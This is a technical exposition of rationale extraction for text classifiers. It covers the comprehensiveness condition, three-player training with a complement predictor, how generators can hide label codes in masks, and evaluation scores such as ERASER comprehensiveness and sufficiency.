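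Another remedy is to fill in the missing pixels so that they are much harder to detect. Rong and colleagues replaced each one with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise. Before this change, the rankings of eight attribution methods when the test removed the most important pixels first were uncorrelated with their rankings when it removed the least important first (rank correlation −0.01). Afterwards the correlation was 0.61. The leak is still a concern in image research, and *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports results on this test specifically to guard against it.

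With text, a simpler option is to delete the selected words and close the gaps. Dropping the blanks from the masked text gives the same closed-up text, so deletion cannot add label information, and the label's entropy given the closed-up text is at least H(Y|R^c). For the drinkers who put their verdicts in different places, deletion hides the link between label and location, so the honest rationale can pass.

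It is less clear how thoroughly deletion hides the mask. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, hold that deleting an explanation, unlike masking it, cannot add information to the remaining text. This claim is too strong in general. For example, many beer reviews begin with the heading "a :" for appearance. If a generator selected the first word of every negative review and the last word of every positive one, then after deletion the negative complements of these reviews would begin with a colon and the positive ones with "a". Deletion also changes the length of the text, which is itself a source of information, so Madsen and colleagues replaced words with a mask token instead.

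Deletion also unbalances the two sides of the condition. I(Y;Z) no longer cancels if the predictor receives the rationale with its positions while the complement predictor receives closed-up text. If a generator selected half of the evidence and encoded the rest of the label in its mask, the code would then count towards meeting the condition. Masking is stricter and sometimes rejects a rationale that doesn't use its mask as a code, while deletion allows harmless links between the mask and the label but also some codes. It would make sense to measure the entropy both ways, because the difference is exactly the label information that the positions of the blanks add to the remaining words.

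Human judges fall in between. Yu and colleagues showed two evaluators the complements, with an asterisk in place of each missing word, and asked them to guess the sentiment. The evaluators could see the mask, but they had not trained on thousands of masks and labels, so their guesses must have depended mostly on the remaining words.

### Estimating the entropies with trained predictors

In practice the condition compares two losses. A predictor's loss on new texts is, on average, the conditional entropy plus an excess that reflects the predictor's own error. Write L_p and L_c for the losses of the predictor and the complement predictor, and e_p and e_c for their excesses. Then

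L_c − L_p = H(Y|R^c) − H(Y|R) + e_c − e_p

A weak complement predictor makes e_c large, which overstates H(Y|R^c) and lets a bad rationale pass. In the toy case, a complement predictor that has learned nothing gives each label a probability of 0.5 and has a loss of one bit. The predictor on the rationale side decodes the first-word code perfectly and has a loss of zero. The estimated margin is therefore one bit, the highest possible, although the rationale's true margin is zero. A weak predictor on the rationale side has the opposite effect and can make a good rationale fail.

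Yu and colleagues equate the losses with the entropies only for predictors of "sufficient representation power". This approximation is still standard, and *Breaking Free from MMI* (2025) uses it. However, a network trained on a finite number of reviews may have a loss well above the lowest possible value.

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines a version of conditional entropy for limited predictors as the lowest expected loss within a chosen family of models. Enlarging the family can only lower this value or leave it unchanged, and the value is guaranteed to equal Shannon's conditional entropy only when the family contains every possible model. The paper illustrates the difference with an intercepted encrypted message, which in Shannon's sense contains the opponent's plans in full but is useless to anyone who can't decrypt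 it. A complement can likewise contain evidence that one network misses and another would find.

This matters most when the generator trains against the complement predictor, because training then rewards the generator for whatever that predictor fails to detect. Xu and colleagues saw this effect in work on fairness, where researchers train networks to produce features that hide a sensitive attribute such as race or gender. On three datasets, the features hid the attribute well from the kind of network used in training, but other kinds of network recovered more of it.

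A network trained from scratch can outperform an adversary with the same architecture. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained an encoder to represent tweets so that one network could predict their sentiment while a second, the adversary, could not predict the author's race (which the dataset infers from dialect and location). After 50 rounds of training, the adversary's accuracy was 49.0%, no better than chance. They then froze the encoder and trained a new network with the same architecture on the same data, and it reached 56.0%. On tweets that had played no part in the adversarial training, it reached 59.7%. In their other three settings, new networks reached 57.3% to 63.1%, although the adversary's accuracy had again been close to 50%.

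Larger adversaries helped Elazar and Goldberg remove more of the information, but not all of it. In *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026), plain logistic regression still recovers a considerable amount of information that adversarial training should have suppressed. The paper names the adversary's limited capacity as one possible cause.

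The comparison with rationales is imperfect because an encoder can change its numbers in any way, while a generator can only choose which words to blank out. The generator therefore has less room to hide evidence from one network while leaving it available to others. It could still leave evidence in the unselected text that its complement predictor handles badly, such as rare words or sarcasm.

A fair test therefore needs a new complement predictor, trained after the generator is fixed. Yu and colleagues did this for the models that had trained without a complement predictor. They mention no such step for the others, whose reported accuracy appears to come from the complement predictor used in training. If so, the comparison favours the models trained against a complement predictor. Adding one to Lei and colleagues' model lowered complement accuracy on the appearance reviews from 74.6% to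 73.2%, a difference that a new predictor could easily erase. The same change to the introspective model lowered it by about twelve points, which a new predictor would be less likely to erase.

Adding capacity does not always help, because a large network can overfit. According to *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021), overfitting distorts estimates of conditional entropy from limited data. An overfitted complement predictor is often confidently wrong on new texts, which makes the complement seem to contain less label information than it does. The complement's predictor is probably more likely to overfit than the rationale's, because the complement is usually many times longer and offers more accidental patterns to memorise.

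Many results are reported as accuracies, which determine the information about the label only to within a range. Rong and colleagues give this range for two equally common labels. If the best possible predictor is right 85.8% of the time, the complement contains between 0.41 and 0.72 bits. The lower figure applies if the predictor assigns a probability of 85.8% to every answer it gives. The higher one applies if it assigns a probability of 100% to its answers on 71.6% of the texts, all of them correct, and performs at chance on the rest, getting half of them right. The introspective generator's rationales gave an accuracy of 87.0%, which corresponds to between 0.44 and 0.74 bits. These nearly equal accuracies could therefore reflect a margin as large as 0.33 bits, or a complement that is more informative than the rationale.

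Losses avoid this ambiguity, but they can only show that the condition fails. H(Y|R^c) can't exceed the complement predictor's expected loss, and H(Y|R) can't be negative, so if that loss is below h, the condition must fail, however good or bad the networks are. A high loss doesn't prove that the condition holds, because a better predictor might still recover the label from the same words. Training several different complement predictors and keeping the lowest loss on new texts narrows the gap between the loss and H(Y|R^c), but the size of the remaining gap can't be known.

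## Training a rationale model against a predictor that sees only the complement

The loss of a complement predictor can guide training as well as test a finished model. In *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, Yu and colleagues train a complement predictor alongside the generator and the predictor, and penalise the generator when the words it leaves out predict the label too well.

### The three-player game

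The generator receives the whole text and outputs the mask. The predictor receives the rationale R, and the complement predictor receives the complement R^c, with blanks in place of the selected words. Each predictor minimises its own cross-entropy:

L_p = min average of −log₂ p̂(Y|R)

L_comp = min average of −log₂ p̂_c(Y|R^c)

Here p̂ and p̂_c are the probabilities that the two networks give to the correct label. Each minimum is the lowest loss that one network can reach while the generator stays fixed, so both values change whenever the generator changes its masks. The generator minimises a weighted sum of four terms:

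L_p + λ_g L_g + λ_s L_s + λ_k L_k

The designer chooses the weights λ. The first term rewards sufficiency, and the second is a hinge loss that enforces comprehensiveness:

L_g = max{L_p − L_comp + h, 0}

Suppose the margin h is 0.5 bits. If the predictor's loss is 0.2 and the complement predictor's is 0.9, the first expression in the braces is −0.2, so L_g is zero and making the complement even less informative would not reduce it. If the complement predictor's loss is only 0.4, L_g is 0.3. For the code that selects the first word for one label and the last word for the other, both losses are zero, so L_g equals the full margin of 0.5.

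The last two terms apply the limits on length and continuity, and are zero as long as the mask stays within them:

L_s = max{Σ Z_i − s, 0}

L_k = max{Σ |Z_i − Z_{i−1}| − c, 0}

The paper's formulas look slightly different. Besides the stray minus sign mentioned earlier, the paper uses L_c for both the complement predictor's loss and the continuity penalty. It also puts the continuity penalty's hinge inside the sum, which would make the penalty zero for every mask once c is at least one, because |Z_i − Z_{i−1}| is never more than one. These are probably slips in the write-up.

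During training, each network takes gradient steps on its own loss. The generator, like that of Lei and colleagues, learns from sampled masks through a policy gradient, which makes high-reward masks more probable. Its reward is its total loss with the sign reversed, except that Yu and colleagues replace both cross-entropies with accuracies, which stay between 0 and 1. Cross-entropy has no upper limit. When a predictor gives the correct label a probability of one in a million, the cross-entropy is about 20 bits, and a few such texts could dominate an update.

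Defining the margin h as a difference in accuracy makes training more stable but ties it less closely to the condition, because accuracy doesn't depend on the predictor's confidence. The generator receives the same penalty whether the complement lets its predictor give the right label a probability of 0.99 or only 0.6, although the complement contains far more information about the label in the first case.

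### What Theorem 1 guarantees

Theorem 1 in the paper states that a generator whose masks satisfy sufficiency, comprehensiveness and compactness is a global minimiser of the generator's loss. If the predictors are powerful enough, L_p equals H(Y|R), which reaches its minimum, H(Y|X), exactly when the rationale is sufficient. L_comp equals H(Y|R^c), so L_g is zero exactly when the comprehensiveness condition holds. The two remaining penalties are zero exactly when the mask is compact. A generator that meets all three conditions therefore minimises every term at once, and so minimises their sum.

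Conversely, if a generator satisfying all the conditions exists, any other generator with the same total must also minimise every term and so satisfy them too. In that case, even a small positive weight λ_g prevents the first-word code from being a global minimum.

However, such a generator may not exist. A drinker may repeat a complaint so often that no selection of eight words can remove it from the rest of the review. The terms then conflict, and their weights determine which solution is best. For example, suppose the text determines the label, h is 0.5, and the best honest selection within the length limit gives L_p = 0.3 and L_comp = 0.4. Its total is 0.3 + 0.4λ_g. The first-word code's total is 0.5λ_g, which is lower whenever λ_g is below 3. A code can therefore beat the honest selection in the three-player game too, if the length limit is tight and the weight on comprehensiveness is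 small.

The theorem also assumes that both predictors are optimal for the current generator, but in practice they lag behind it as it changes. It describes where the minimum is but doesn't show that gradient steps will reach it, and it uses entropies, while the generator's reward uses accuracies.

### The introspective generator

Yu and colleagues tested the complement predictor with the generator of Lei and colleagues and with their own introspective generator, which predicts the label before it selects any words. They trained the introspective generator's classifier beforehand, and the recurrent network that chooses the mask receives the predicted label as its starting state.

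The classifier computes its label from the text, so the introspective generator as a whole is still a function of the text, and Theorem 1 applies to it unchanged. A sufficiently powerful ordinary generator could do everything the introspective one can, but the introspective design makes a good generator easier to learn. It also makes a code easier to learn, and with only two players it produced the drop in rationale quality described earlier, which is why the paper calls the three-player game critical for the introspective model.

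### Results on beer reviews and relations

The first test used beer reviews that discuss several aspects, each labeled positive or negative for appearance. Yu and colleagues trained the models on 80,000 reviews. In about 1,000 others, annotations mark the sentences about appearance, which contain about 18% of the words on average. They measured precision (the share of selected words that fall in these sentences) with 10% of the words selected, and recall (the share of words in these sentences that the model selected) with 20% selected. They tuned every model for accuracy, without using the annotations. The results are given as percentages.

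| Model | Accuracy, 10% selected | Precision, 10% selected | Accuracy, 20% selected | Recall, 20% selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 65.70 | 17.75 | 72.31 | 19.84 |
| Lei and colleagues | 82.05 | 86.14 | 83.88 | 79.98 |
| The same, with complement predictor | 83.45 | 86.54 | 84.25 | 85.16 |
| Introspective | 87.10 | 68.37 | 87.50 | 59.63 |
| The same, with complement predictor | 86.16 | 85.67 | 86.86 | 79.40 |

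Adding the complement predictor raised the introspective model's precision by 17 points and its recall by 20, and lowered its accuracy by about one point or less. For the model of Lei and colleagues, precision barely changed, recall rose by five points, and accuracy improved slightly.

The introspective model's gain mostly reverses a loss that introspection had caused. Its final precision and recall are within a point of those of Lei and colleagues' original two-player model. The full system improves on that model in accuracy, by four points with 10% of the words selected. The annotations are also a coarse measure, because they mark whole sentences by topic. A generator that selected "a" and "with" from a sentence about appearance would have perfect precision.

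For a harder test, Yu and colleagues cut the reviews down to the passages on appearance. They kept the text from headings such as "appearance :" and "a :" up to the next heading, which gave 12,000 training reviews. Every remaining word is on topic, so the generator has to select the words that express the verdict. A second task was to classify the relation, such as "cause and effect", between two marked entities in a sentence, such as "viruses" and "infections". It had 19 labels. Rationales averaged eight words in four pieces for the reviews and six words in three pieces for the relations.

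Neither dataset has annotated rationales, so the main evidence is complement accuracy. For the two-player models, this comes from a predictor trained afterwards. In the whole-text row, the rationale contains every word and the complement is blank, so that row's complement accuracy serves as a floor.

| Model | Reviews: accuracy | Reviews: complement accuracy | Relations: accuracy | Relations: complement accuracy |
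|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole text as rationale | 87.1 | 51.3 | 77.8 | 4.9 |
| Random words | 74.3 | 83.1 | 51.8 | 64.9 |
| Lei and colleagues | 81.4 | 74.6 | 73.5 | 36.8 |
| The same, with complement predictor | 82.9 | 73.2 | 75.0 | 30.9 |
| Introspective | 87.0 | 85.8 | 75.2 | 56.6 |
| The same, with complement predictor | 85.3 | 73.6 | 76.2 | 29.1 |

As before, the introspective model gains far more than the model of Lei and colleagues. On the relations, its complement accuracy falls by more than 27 points, compared with 5.9 for their model. The small drop for their model on the reviews may be noise, since the tables give one figure per model and no spread over training runs.

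Even after training against a complement predictor, accuracy on the complements is still well above the floor. If the floor is 0 and accuracy on full texts is 100, the introspective model's complements fall from 96 to 62 on the reviews and from 71 to 33 on the relations. The unselected part of a review therefore still supports well over half of the full review's improvement over guessing.

The 4.9% floor for relations is, if anything, slightly too low. With 19 labels, the most common one must account for at least 5.3% of the sentences, so a predictor that always chose it would score above the floor. The difference is small compared with the 29.1% that a predictor can reach from the complements.

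It isn't clear that the introspective three-player model satisfies the comprehensiveness condition on the reviews. If both of its predictors were the best possible, a rationale accuracy of 85.3% would mean that the rationale contains between 0.40 and 0.71 bits of information about the label, and a complement accuracy of 73.6% would mean that the complement contains between 0.17 and 0.47 bits. The rationale could therefore contain as much as 0.54 bits more than the complement, or slightly less than it.

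The length limit probably explains part of the remainder. The two three-player models started eleven points apart in complement accuracy on the reviews, but both end at about 73%, as one would expect if eight words were often too few to hold all the evidence.

The printed examples for relations show an improvement and a side effect. In a sentence saying that only four strains of avian influenza viruses "have caused human infections", the model of Lei and colleagues selects "viruses, only four have caused" and omits the second entity, while the three-player model includes "human infections". In a sentence about someone who spent a year working for a software company to pay off college loans, the three-player model selects "working for a software company" but also "loans", which has no bearing on whether the company produces the software. Yu and colleagues suspect that such words correlate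 with the labels in this dataset.

### What human readers could still guess

Complement accuracy depends on a network's predictions, but the two human evaluators also judged complements of the single-aspect reviews. They first guessed the sentiment, then said whether the remaining words had given them enough information to do so. Yu and colleagues chose this order because evaluators asked only whether the sentiment could be guessed might answer "unknown" too readily to save time.

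The evaluators judged 54.0% of the three-player introspective model's complements unguessable, compared with 43.5% for the two-player model of Lei and colleagues. Their guesses were right 58.0% of the time for the three-player model and 63.5% for the two-player model, where 50% is chance. The published figures imply that on the complements they called unguessable, they were right about 51% of the time for the three-player model and about 56% for the two-player model. The three-player figure is close to chance, so those complements did not help them guess.

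The difference is statistically significant, but one model has both introspection and a complement predictor and the other has neither, so the comparison can't separate their effects. The judgements were also rather noisy. On 50 shared examples, the evaluators agreed about guessability 76% of the time, while random answers at these rates would agree about half the time.

Human evaluators predicted the label from the complement much less accurately than the networks did. For the three-player model, the evaluators were right 58.0% of the time and the complement predictor 73.6%. Training on labelled complements let the predictor use faint statistical regularities in the remaining words, or the pattern of the blanks. The human figure is more relevant if a rationale is meant to leave a person with no other reasons for the label, but the network's figure is more useful as a test for codes.

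### Question retrieval on AskUbuntu

On AskUbuntu, a collection of technical questions about the Ubuntu operating system, the rationales scored only slightly higher than their complements. The task is to rank other questions by their relevance to a given one. The score is mean average precision (MAP), which is higher when relevant questions rank nearer the top. Yu and colleagues treated the task as classifying pairs of questions as related or unrelated, and selected 20% of the words in each.

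The model scored 51.55 with full questions and 38.97 with blank ones. Without a complement predictor, the complements scored higher than the rationales in both the introspective model and the model of Lei and colleagues. Adding one to the introspective model raised the rationale score from 45.08 to 48.55 and lowered the complement score from 49.27 to 48.37, so the final rationales score only 0.18 points higher than the text they leave out. For the model of Lei and colleagues, the rationale score rose from 43.64 to 48.58 and the complement score fell from 47.84 to 46.13.

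The paper gives two explanations. The first is that technical questions contain more informative words than fit in a fifth of the text. The second is that training was awkward. Early on, the generator gave almost every word a selection probability below 0.5. Sampling still picked some words during training, but at test time the generator kept only words above 0.5 and so selected nothing. The validation score therefore stayed flat while the predictor might already be overfitting, and the authors couldn't tell when to stop. To address this, they first trained a classifier on full questions, then froze it and used it as both predictors while the generator learned, and finally trained everything together. The best validation score often came within the first few epochs of this last stage, perhaps before the generator had learned much from the game.

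### An earlier design for finding every insult

A year earlier, Carton, Mei and Resnick (2018), in *Extractive Adversarial Networks*, had trained a generator against a network that receives the unselected words. Yu and colleagues learned of this work later and acknowledge it in a revised version of their paper. Carton and colleagues had a different purpose, which was to help moderators find personal attacks in Wikipedia comments. A minimal rationale may pick out one insult and skip the rest, which could suggest to the commenter that the other insults were acceptable.

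Their targets are scores for how strongly a comment attacks someone, so both predictors use squared error. The generator's extra penalty is

[f₂(R^c) − f₂(blank)]²

where f₂(R^c) is the complement predictor's output for the unselected words and f₂(blank) is its output for a comment with every word masked. The penalty is zero when the complement is no more informative to the network than an empty comment. This is a stricter target than the hinge of Yu and colleagues, which stops at the margin h.

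A generator that works well selects many words from an abusive comment and none from a polite one, so a complement predictor could detect abuse from the blanks left by the selected words. To prevent this, Carton and colleagues sort each training batch by target score and, for about half of the comments, replace the mask with one from the opposite end of the batch. Abusive comments then have few blanks as often as many, so the number of blanks no longer indicates abuse.

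The swap has a second effect that the paper does not discuss. An abusive comment with a polite comment's mask keeps its insults, so the complement predictor regularly trains on the words that the generator is learning to remove. In the game of Yu and colleagues, by contrast, a successful generator removes the evidence from every complement, and the complement predictor may get worse at recognising it. But the swap also makes codes harder to catch, because a complement predictor that has learned to ignore the blanks can't detect a code in the mask, except through the evidence that the code leaves unselected.

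To evaluate the method, 40 students highlighted the attacks in 1,089 comments. With the complement predictor, the model found 58% of the highlighted words, up from 49%, while precision stayed at 48%. F1 rose from 0.49 to 0.53, close to the 0.55 that an average student achieves against the majority of the others. Predictions of the attack scores were as good as before. Setting the predictor's output for an empty rationale close to "no attack", instead of letting it start at about 0.5, had already raised F1 by a similar amount, from 0.44 to 0.49.

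The gain was modest because an ordinary rationale model can already be more comprehensive than its objective requires, which leaves less for a complement predictor to improve. Carton and colleagues removed each selected phrase in turn and recalculated the generator's loss. Without the complement predictor, 65% of the removals lowered the loss, so most of the phrases weren't strictly necessary. The generator had no way to determine in advance which phrases mattered, so it selected extra ones to reduce the risk of missing any that did.

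### Why the game is hard to train

*Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (2021), by the four researchers who had proposed the three-player game, describes a training problem it calls interlocking. The predictor trains only on the text the generator selects. If the generator starts with a poor selection, the predictor adapts to it and does badly on anything else, so a better selection looks worse.

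In the paper's example, every text has two sentences and the first is more informative. A predictor trained on first sentences has a loss of 1 on them and 20 on second sentences. A predictor trained on second sentences has a loss of 2 on them and 10 on first sentences. If the generator begins by selecting the second sentence, switching to the first would raise the loss from 2 to 10, so it keeps selecting the second.

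The paper proves that this is a general property of the two-player objective. For any fixed predictor, the expected loss is linear in the probability of selecting the first sentence. If the predictor is always the best one for the current generator, the loss at each point is the lowest of many such lines, so the loss curve is concave. Its low points are at the ends, "always the first" and "always the second", and gradient steps can end up at either.

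A complement predictor can get the generator to switch to the first sentence. Suppose it has the same losses as the predictor in the example. While the generator selects the second sentence, the complement predictor trains on the first and has a loss of 1. With h = 1, the hinge is 2 − 1 + 1 = 2, so the generator's total is 2 + 2λ_g. If the generator switches to the first sentence, the predictor's loss rises to 10, but the complement predictor's loss rises to 20 because it now receives the unfamiliar second sentence. The hinge drops to zero and the total is 10. Switching therefore lowers the total only if λ_g exceeds 4. Below that, the generator stays stuck on the second sentence.

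This may explain why researchers disagree about how much the third player helps. Brinner and Zarrieß (2024), in *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, say that it addresses interlocking. The 2021 paper by the researchers who proposed the game lists it among the methods that do not address interlocking, and says that such methods still need careful tuning or lose accuracy. In the example, each view is right for some values of λ_g.

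The game also proved difficult in later experiments. *Textual Explanations and Critiques in Recommendation Systems* (2022) reports that both three-player models were unstable on beer reviews and attributes this to the policy gradient. Brinner and Zarrieß rebuilt the two-player and three-player designs with BERT-type models and tested them on film reviews and on abstracts from invasion biology. They measured how far the classifier's probability for the correct label fell when they removed the highest-scoring words. As intended, the complement predictor increased this fall, from 0.210 to 0.354 on the film reviews and from 0.367 to 0.472 on the abstracts.

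The other results were mixed. Agreement with human highlights fell on the film reviews (F1 from 0.449 to 0.422) and rose slightly on the abstracts (0.286 to 0.296). Classification improved on the film reviews, from 0.930 to 0.955, but declined on the abstracts, from 0.753 to 0.703. The consistent gains in the 2019 paper evidently don't extend to every model and dataset.

### A comprehensive rationale can still contain a code

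Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021) argue in *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* that even a well-trained three-player game would not rule out codes. They imagine a selector that uses a black-box classifier to predict the sentiment of a text, then selects the first word if the prediction is positive and the first two words if it is negative. A second classifier learns to decode this. If a complement predictor forces the selector to include all the evidence, the selector can add that evidence to the first one or two words, and the second classifier can still use only the code. They consider this outcome worse because the longer rationale looks much more reasonable.

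Their particular code would fail in the game as Yu and colleagues define it. The complement has a blank wherever the selector took a word, so a complement predictor could infer the label by counting the blanks at the start of the text. L_comp would then be as low as L_p, and the selector would incur the full penalty h.

The generator can encode the label in the rationale while the complement reveals almost nothing about it. Suppose the generator selects all the evidence, then adds one "the" to the rationale of a positive review and one "a" to that of a negative review, in reviews that contain many of both. Either word could have filled the blank left in the complement, so the blank gives almost no information about the label. The evidence and the added word each determine the label, so the predictor's loss, L_p, is zero whichever one it uses, and no term in the generator's loss depends on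 which one that is. When the evidence alone leaves some uncertainty about the label, the added word lowers L_p, so training can favour including it.

This shows that the three-player game offers no guarantee against codes, but it doesn't show that trained models often combine evidence with a code. The experiments by Zheng and colleagues don't show whether they do, because they used two-player models. The researchers replaced single words in film-review sentences with synonyms and looked only at cases where the prediction stayed the same. The rationale changed in 33.5% of these cases for one model and 22.6% for the other. Graduate students who tried to match the rationales to the original and altered sentences were right 45 times out of 80, about as often as they would have been by guessing. The selectors were clearly hard to understand, but a selector can be unstable without using a code.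 Liu and colleagues (2025) cite the argument as a reason to look for the cause of degeneration, since methods that add another module to the game can still fail.

### Optimising the mask without a game

Rationales can carry a hidden code for the label only if a predictor learns to decode it. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, which Brinner and Zarrieß first published in 2023, prevents this by not training any predictor on rationales. Its method, MaRC, takes a classifier already trained on full texts, keeps it fixed, and searches directly for a mask for each text.

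The mask values λ_i lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so gradients can pass through them and the method needs no policy gradient. Each word's numerical representation x_i is blended with that of a padding token b, which the classifier has learned to ignore:

rationale: λ_i x_i + (1 − λ_i) b

complement: (1 − λ_i) x_i + λ_i b

The search looks for mask values that give the chosen class a high probability with the rationale and a low probability with the complement. It also penalises large masks. To favour whole phrases, each word has a weight that also raises or lowers the mask values of its neighbours, and another penalty encourages this influence to reach further.

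The method performed worse without the term for the complement. On film reviews, removing the highest-scoring words lowered the classifier's confidence by an average of 0.518 with the full method and 0.304 without that term. The F1 for agreement with human highlights also dropped, from 0.473 to 0.396. The search is slow and can take two to three minutes for one text.

Brinner and Zarrieß later trained a single model to produce such masks in one pass. It classifies the full text and scores every word for each class, then classifies the resulting rationale and complement. Its weights are not adjusted to classify these altered texts better, so it cannot learn a code. Removing the highest-scoring words lowered the probability of the correct label by 0.851 on film reviews and 0.697 on the abstracts, about 2.4 and 1.5 times the drops for their three-player model. The single model classified texts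 as well as an ordinary classifier.

A fixed classifier avoids codes but tests a weaker property than the comprehensiveness condition. In the three-player game, the complement predictor learns whatever the complements reveal. A fixed classifier only shows how a network trained on full texts classifies the complement, and that network can be confidently wrong. For example, a film review might contain both praise and complaints and have an overall positive label. A mask that selects all the praise leaves a complement full of complaints, which the classifier labels negative. Under MaRC, this is a success because the probability of "positive" is low. If the same thing happened in every mixed review, however, a complement predictor could learn to reverse the apparent sentiment, and H(Y|R^c) for those reviews would be close to zero.

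## Comprehensiveness scores for a model that is already trained

Brinner and Zarrieß compared masks by removing the highest-scoring words and recording how far a classifier's confidence fell. Much of the research on explanations now uses "comprehensiveness" to mean this kind of measurement. It requires only an already trained model and no complement predictor.

### The ERASER scores

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) introduced the standard version in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people have marked the evidence for each label. They took the idea from Yu and colleagues and turned the condition into a difference between two probabilities:

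comprehensiveness score = p(ŷ|x) − p(ŷ|x∖r)

Here x is one text, r is its rationale, x∖r is the text with the rationale removed, and ŷ is the label that the model predicts for the whole text. A high score means that removing the rationale made the model much less confident in its prediction, and a negative score means that it made the model more confident. The companion score gives the model the rationale alone:

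sufficiency score = p(ŷ|x) − p(ŷ|r)

For this one a low value is good, because the rationale should leave the model about as confident as the whole text does.

Suppose a trained classifier gives the swamp-water review a probability of 0.95 of being negative. Without the six words of its rationale ("cloudy", "lots", "pretty gross", "no lacing"), the probability falls only to 0.70, because "swamp water" and "no head" remain. The comprehensiveness score is the difference, 0.25. If the six words alone give 0.90, the sufficiency score is 0.05.

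Many explanation methods rank words instead of selecting them. They may use attention weights, gradients, or LIME, which fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of the text. For rankings, DeYoung and colleagues remove the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words and average the drops in the predicted class's probability. Take a review of 100 words that the classifier calls negative with probability 0.90. Removing the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 words might lower this to 0.88, 0.80, 0.65, 0.45 and 0.25. The drops are 0.02, 0.10, 0.25, 0.45 and 0.65, and their average is 0.29. The published formula also counts a step zero and divides by six. If no words are removed at that step, it adds nothing to the sum and the score becomes 0.245.

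These are some of the averaged comprehensiveness scores that DeYoung and colleagues report for one type of BERT-based classifier. Movies is a set of film reviews. In FEVER, the classifier judges whether a source supports a claim, and in e-SNLI, it judges how two short sentences relate.

| Ranking | Movies | FEVER | e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.129 | 0.037 | 0.105 |
| Gradient | 0.142 | 0.059 | 0.180 |
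| LIME | 0.187 | 0.212 | 0.437 |
| Random | 0.058 | 0.034 | 0.081 |

A raw score means little without a baseline such as the random rankings. Attention has similar scores on Movies (0.129) and e-SNLI (0.105), but the Movies score is more than twice the random score, while the e-SNLI score is only about 1.3 times it. On FEVER, attention scores barely higher than a random ranking. Comprehensiveness and agreement with human highlights can also rank methods differently. On Movies, attention matched the human annotations much better than LIME did but scored lower on comprehensiveness.

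DeYoung and colleagues did not compute these scores for models that select words and then predict from the selection. They regard such models as faithful by construction and report only how well the selected words agree with human rationales. The benchmark therefore has no comprehensiveness scores for the models whose codes led Yu and colleagues to propose the condition.

### How the score differs from the condition

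The comprehensiveness condition concerns how well the best possible predictor could recover the true label from the unselected parts of texts, across a whole population of texts. The ERASER score instead uses one fixed model on a single text, with the model's own prediction in place of the true label.

The largest change is that the model is fixed. Suppose a classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 on every review, positive or negative, and only 0.55 when the rationale is removed. Every rationale then scores 0.35, which would be a strong result on Movies. But the classifier still labels every complement correctly, so the complements completely determine the label and H(Y|R^c) is zero.

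No comprehensiveness score, however high, shows that the complement lacks label information. A classifier that is wrong about every complement still reveals the label, as in the example of the mixed film reviews. If the classifier's confidence fell to exactly 0.5, its output would no longer reveal the label, but a network trained on complements might still find evidence that this classifier had never learned to use.

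When the score is computed with the predicted label, it does not depend on the true label. A useless classifier might answer "positive" with near certainty whenever a review contains the word "the". If the rationale is every "the" in the review, removing it reverses the prediction and the score is close to 1. This rationale explains the classifier very well but does not explain the label at all, because all the evidence about the film is in the complement.

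The ERASER score is computed for each text, so it can identify a single rationale that its model hardly depends on, whereas an average over a population can hide bad rationales among good ones. The score can even reveal a simple code. If the generator selects "really" from the swamp-water review, an ordinary classifier will be almost as confident without that word, so the score will be near zero. But scores are also low when a text repeats itself, as when a reviewer makes the same complaint twice. The test works in this example because the classifier was trained on full texts, whereas a rationale model's own predictor has trained only on rationales, so even its response to the whole review is hard to interpret.

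### Human rationales and normalised scores

Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, tested whether removing the evidence people mark for a label has a large effect, as one might expect. They used six datasets and four kinds of classifier, from logistic regression to the pretrained language model RoBERTa. They set negative differences to zero and reversed the sufficiency score so that higher is better, as it is for comprehensiveness.

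The comprehensiveness of human rationales ranged from about 0.3 to 0.5 with RoBERTa and was far lower with logistic regression and random forests. But on five of the six datasets, the rationales were less sufficient for RoBERTa than for the simpler classifiers, although RoBERTa was more accurate. The rationales were the same for every classifier, so these differences came from the classifiers. The scores also kept changing during training after accuracy had levelled off.

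Some scores are low because annotators missed evidence. In one abusive Wikipedia comment, the annotator marked one insult and missed another. The marked words had a sufficiency of 1.0 but a comprehensiveness of 0.001, because the second insult was enough for the classifier. The low score is correct, since the evidence was redundant and the marked words were not necessary.

Other low scores reflect the classifier's default answer. The comment "makes sense. have a good one." contains no attack, so the annotator marked nothing. This empty rationale had a sufficiency of 0.971 because the classifier predicts "no attack" even for a blank comment. Its comprehensiveness was zero because there was nothing to remove.

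To allow for such defaults, Carton and colleagues measure how much confidence the model loses when the whole text is missing. They call this the null difference, and divide the comprehensiveness score by it:

normalised comprehensiveness = max(0, p(ŷ|x) − p(ŷ|x∖r)) / max(0, p(ŷ|x) − p(ŷ|blank))

Suppose a model gives its predicted label a probability of 0.9 for the whole text, 0.7 without the rationale and 0.6 for a blank text. The ordinary comprehensiveness score is 0.2, but removing all the text lowers the probability by only 0.3, so the normalised score is 0.2/0.3, or 0.67. Normalised scores are capped at 1. On FEVER, normalising largely removed a difference in scores between claims that the source supports and claims that it refutes, which suggests that the difference came from the model's bias. On film reviews, a difference between the classes remained.

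The correction works poorly when the null difference is small. For the friendly comment above, it is 1 − 0.971, or 0.029. Any highlight whose removal lowered the model's confidence by that much would get a perfect normalised score. Setting negative differences to zero also distorts the scores. If removing random words lowers confidence by 0.1 in half of the texts and raises it by 0.1 in the other half, the average change is zero, but the average clipped score is 0.05.

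Carton and colleagues also returned randomly chosen words from the human rationales to the complement, a few at a time, to show patterns that a score at one rationale length would miss. When a rationale contains several words that each reveal the label, its sufficiency should fall slowly and its comprehensiveness quickly, because one returned word is enough to reveal the label. They found this pattern in the film reviews, the review snippets and the Wikipedia comments. In e-SNLI and a reading-comprehension dataset, sufficiency fell quickly and comprehensiveness slowly, which suggests that the words reveal the label only in combination.

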